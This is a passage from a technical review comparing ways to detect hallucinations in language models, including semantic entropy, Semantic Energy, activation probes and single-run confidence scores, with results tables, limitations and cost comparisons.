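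However, the score can miss complete disagreement between samples. Suppose a model gives each of three cities a probability of one third, and each sample names a different one. All three log-probabilities are −1.1, so the variance is zero. Matching tokens by position is also unreliable when the samples are worded differently, because position 5 might be a city in one sample and a verb in another.

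On 100 questions that can't be answered from the accompanying passage, the method flagged 72% of tokens from a 125-million-parameter model, 65% from a one-billion-parameter model and 27% from a seven-billion-parameter model. These are the rates at which the variance exceeded the threshold, and they were not compared with labelled errors. Kumar presents them as hallucination rates and concludes that larger models are more reliable. But any definite answer to these questions would lack support in the passage, so the largest model's low rate could mean that it made up answers more consistently.

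### Ten identical wrong answers

If all ten samples say "Sydney", there is one group with a share of 1, and the semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten samples of "Canberra" also give 0. SelfCheckGPT finds no contradictions in either set, and token scores from a single run may show high confidence in either answer. Both sampling and token scores can therefore miss errors that the model makes confidently.

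Sampling can also make a model look more certain than it is. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95, ten samples will all be "Sydney" about 60% of the time (0.95^10). At 0.999, they will all be "Sydney" 99% of the time. When all ten agree, semantic entropy is zero in both cases, although the model's probabilities differ.

Ma and colleagues report that in some datasets, the model is wrong on nearly half of the questions it answers with full consistency. They explain that an answer's probability only measures how likely the model is to give that answer relative to others. This probability would reflect the chance of being right only if the training data covered all possible responses and the model had learned that data without bias, and neither condition holds.

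Their alternative, Semantic Energy, uses logits because the softmax discards their overall level. The energy of an answer is minus the average logit of its tokens. The energy of a group adds up the energies of its answers and divides by the total number of samples:

U(C_k) = (1/n) Σ_(i in C_k) (1/T_i) Σ_t −z(x_t^(i))

where T_i is the number of tokens in answer i. Lower energy means less uncertainty. If the average logit is 20, a group with all ten samples has an energy of −20 and a group with six has −12. The score therefore combines how often the model gives an answer with how high its logits are.

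Ma and colleagues compared the two scores on factual questions from TriviaQA and CSQA, a Chinese dataset. The last two columns give the AUROC for questions where all the sampled answers fell into one group.

| Model | Dataset | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic entropy, one group | Semantic Energy, one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
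| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.500 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE 21B | CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.500 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE 21B | TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.500 | 0.658 |

Semantic entropy is zero for all the one-group questions, so it must score 0.5 on them. Semantic Energy does better than chance there, so consistent answers still differ in a way that helps identify errors. But semantic entropy is the only baseline, and almost any score that varies with the model's confidence could beat a constant. Testing the average log-probability of the same answers would show whether the level of the logits matters.

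The spilled-energy results give reason for doubt, because there the level of the logits predicted errors in opposite directions for closely related models.

### Probes on common misconceptions

A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations inside the model. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, use logistic regression:

p(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector at the last token of an answer, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and the probe learns w and b from labelled answers. They trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, with correct and incorrect answers supplied for each. No question appeared in both the training and test data.

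The table compares the probes with three scores based on the model's output. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct.

| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

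Cho and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of questions. The model produces the misconception with high confidence, so any score based on its output reflects which answer it is likely to produce, whether or not that answer is true. The probe can use other information in the activations.

That explanation is plausible, but the design also favours probes. A semantic entropy computed only from the question would be the same for the right and the wrong answer in a pair. Its AUROC would then be close to 0.5 even if it was good at identifying the questions the model gets wrong. The probe's score depends on the supplied answer, so it can differ between the two.

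Another limitation is that the errors are in supplied answers, not in text the model generated itself. Cho and colleagues leave detecting errors in freely generated text to future work. An advantage of supplied answers is that their correctness labels come with the dataset and don't depend on another language model's judgment.

The probes' advantage also disappears on more ordinary questions. With the Qwen model, P(True) scored AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on science questions, commonsense questions and claims to verify. A simplified probe, which only compares an answer's distances from the average right answer and the average wrong answer, scored 0.91 to 0.97 across the four datasets, including TruthfulQA.

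The information in the activations appears to affect what the model writes. When Cho and colleagues added the probe's direction to the Qwen model's activations during generation, the model's error rate on 617 held-out TruthfulQA questions fell from 56% to 52%. Subtracting the direction raised the rate to 61%, while random directions had almost no effect.

However, a probe trained on one kind of question may fail on another. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. On HaluEval, whose examples have a different structure, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, which means they often ranked wrong answers above correct ones. Training on several datasets raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models tested. A probe therefore needs varied training data and needs to be tested on the kind of text it will monitor.

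### Sampling against scores from one run

Since a sample of answers is only an estimate of the model's distribution over answers, a detector may be able to get much of the same information from the distribution itself. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested this on factual questions with short answers and no supplied passage. Their score uses the entropy H of the 100 most probable candidates for the first token of the answer, after skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:":

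confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

It ranges from 0, if all 100 candidates are equally likely, to 1, if one has all the probability. It is 0.89 for the toy distribution over Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, which has an entropy of 0.52 nats.

The comparison was with semantic agreement, not semantic entropy. It used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, another factual dataset, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

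| Dataset | Model | First-token confidence | Semantic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.874 |
| PopQA | Mistral 7B | 0.842 | 0.775 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.895 | 0.867 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.794 | 0.778 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral 7B | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.772 | 0.741 |

First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for semantic agreement. The difference was statistically significant in three of the six rows, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that first-token confidence matches semantic agreement. First-token confidence needs one answer, while semantic agreement needs eleven (one greedy and ten sampled) and an NLI model to compare them. Combining the two scores raised the average AUROC by only 0.021 over first-token confidence alone.

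One likely reason for these results is that agreement among ten samples can take only eleven values, so many questions tie at full agreement. The first-token distribution can still separate these questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) notes that average confidence tends to rise with the length of a name, which is a reason to score the first token instead of averaging over the answer.

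Gabriel and Wang warn that their score will miss falsehoods the model states confidently, and that the results may not hold for long texts. They used a model from the Qwen family to judge which answers were right, which could have favoured the answers of the Qwen model they tested. They didn't compare the score with the probability of the whole answer, which also takes little compute.

Villani and colleagues made a broader comparison with their Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), which needs only one answer and combines the answer's mean and maximum entropy. They ranked 17 methods in 80 experiments covering factual, reasoning and reading-comprehension questions. CES had an average rank of 6.29, close to the best average of 6.16. It did better than semantic entropy in 72% of direct comparisons, but the overall difference between them was not significant. It also beat SelfCheckGPT in 80% of experiments,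 but the experiments used short answers, and SelfCheckGPT's design suits longer ones.

That result does not prove that the methods are equally good. In the ranking test, two methods' average ranks had to differ by about 2.8 places to count as significantly different. The labels may also be unreliable, because they came from GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that was itself one of the ten tested.

The gap between CES and the other methods varies by dataset and model. On TriviaQA, with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, CES scored 0.719, semantic entropy 0.703 and SelfCheckGPT 0.709, differences well within the margin of error. With GPT-4o-mini, CES scored 0.636, semantic entropy 0.555 and SelfCheckGPT 0.554. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, semantic entropy was close to chance with both models, at 0.525 and 0.536, while CES scored 0.685 and 0.669.

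Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 scores, including semantic entropy, on four tasks and three models, and found none that worked reliably across all of them. Semantic entropy was not among the seven scores with the highest average AUROC. Those seven included the probability of the whole answer, which needs only one generation, and CocoaMSP, which adjusts that probability using the disagreement among samples. CocoaMSP's ranking of responses correlated at 0.78 or higher with the ranking by answer probability alone, so the samples changed the order only moderately.

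Response length was in the top seven too. On RAGTruth, which tests faithfulness to a source, it was the best score for the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, with an AUROC of 0.75. Longer responses have more room for unsupported claims, and the share containing at least one such claim rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest fifth. Among responses of similar length, length predicted unsupported claims only slightly better than chance. A detector may therefore look useful on long texts mainly because it picks out the longest ones.

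Of the four tasks, only RAGTruth has human labels. A Llama model labelled the other three, and its labels largely matched those of a second judge, a Qwen model, on the two tasks with short responses. On long factual texts, the Qwen judge marked fewer claims as hallucinated, but this did not change how the uncertainty scores compared.

### Probes for names and dates in long texts

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag made-up names, dates, places and citations as a model writes them. These are mostly factual errors. The researchers had several models write long answers on topics such as science, law and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then found the entities in each answer and searched the web for supporting evidence. Entities without enough evidence counted as hallucinated.

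A linear probe scores each token from activations near the end of the network, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. A second version, the LoRA probe, also adds small trained adjustments to the model's earlier layers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The probes were not trained on data from HealthBench, which consists of medical prompts, or MATH, which tests mathematical reasoning.

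| Score | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

In long texts (LongFact and HealthBench), semantic entropy did no better than token entropy, even when adapted for long texts, and the probes did much better than both. The probes' lead was less consistent on short factual answers. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, token entropy scored 0.938, the linear probe 0.918 and semantic entropy 0.910. Sampling helped more with reasoning. On MATH, semantic entropy beat token entropy with both Llama models, which conflicts with the near-chance results of Villani and colleagues on GSM8K. The two studies may have grouped worked solutions differently.

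The labels contain many errors. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 sampled entities. In a test with deliberately inserted mistakes, the labelling process caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged entities. The same process labelled the training and test data, so a probe could score higher by learning which entities Claude tends to flag. Entropy can't benefit in this way, so part of the gap between the two methods may come from the labels.

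Even by these labels, the LoRA probe caught only 72% of hallucinated entities on LongFact at a false-alarm rate of 10% per entity, compared with 39% for semantic entropy. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for practical use. When they had the system stop and abstain on short factual questions after a high probe score, it lost about half of its correct answers in achieving a meaningful reduction in errors. The probes also don't target false relationships between real entities, such as naming the wrong author for a real book.

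Probes trained on one model did almost as well on text from another, with AUROC usually 0.02 to 0.04 lower. They need only the second model's text, so a probe in an open model could check the output of a closed one, though this requires an extra forward pass through the open model. The transfer also suggests that the probes detect general features of dubious text as well as the writing model's uncertainty. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes miss more complex patterns, and reports better detection with small neural networks.

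### Why results from different studies can't be ranked

Picking the method with the highest AUROC across these studies would be a mistake, as the results for semantic entropy on TriviaQA show.

| Study | Model | AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Villani and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0.555 |
| Hoche and colleagues | Average of three small models | 0.577 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 0.696 |
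| Villani and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 0.703 |
| Ma and colleagues | ERNIE 21B | 0.751 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.810 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.910 |

The AUROCs range from close to chance to excellent, although the method and dataset are nominally the same. Two closely related eight-billion-parameter Llama models differ by 0.2. The studies used different questions, prompts, numbers of samples, grouping tools and judges of correctness, any of which can change the AUROC. A difference of 0.05 between methods is meaningful only if both scored the same answers against the same labels.

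None of these comparisons tests step-to-step JSD against semantic entropy on the same data. Agnimo and colleagues include some divergences among their 46 scores, but these compare each next-token distribution with a uniform one. It is therefore unknown how step-to-step JSD and semantic entropy would compare on factual errors, though JSD alone was near chance on arithmetic.

### Access and cost

Most single-run scores need log-probabilities for several candidate tokens at each step. Villani and colleagues obtained them through commercial interfaces for GPT-4o-mini and three versions of GPT-4.1, but note that some providers don't return them. Newer models may not offer the same access, so users would need to check each model's documentation. First-token confidence also needs to be recalculated if the interface returns fewer than the 100 candidates that Gabriel and Wang used.

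Sampling works with any interface that returns text, but each sample takes about as much computation to generate as the original answer, and comparing the samples takes more. Twenty answers form 190 pairs, and NLI grouping took about 1.2 seconds per question in experiments by Hoche and colleagues. Their encoder, which reads each answer only once, took 0.03 seconds. Neither figure includes generating the answers.

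A linear probe adds almost no computation to running the model and can score each token as the model produces it. Its main drawback is that it needs labelled data, about 25,000 examples for the main probes of Obeso and colleagues.

| Method | Access needed | Answers generated | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instability signal (JSD plus entropy) | Log-probabilities of the top candidates at every step | 1 | Hesitation at any step, mostly through entropy | Confident errors |
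| First-token confidence | Log-probabilities of the top candidates at the first answer token | 1 | Hesitation over how to begin a short answer | Confident errors, and rival answers that start with the same token |
| Calibrated Entropy Score | Log-probabilities at every step, and a set of reference answers | 1 | Answers with unusually high entropy | Confident errors, and many errors in answers of under ten tokens |
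| Semantic entropy | Text, plus log-probabilities in the weighted version | Usually 5 to 20 | Questions that get conflicting answers | Errors that the model repeats, and which of the conflicting answers is wrong |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text only | 1, plus several samples | Sentences that other samples contradict | Errors that the model repeats |
| Variance across samples | Log-probability of each written token | 3 in Kumar's tests | Positions where confidence varies between samples | Repeated errors, and disagreement between equally likely answers |
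| Semantic Energy | Raw logits | Several | Conflicting answers, and some repeated errors | Repeated errors with high logits |
| Probe | Internal activations, and labelled training data | 1 | Errors like those in its training data, including some misconceptions | Errors unlike those in its training data |
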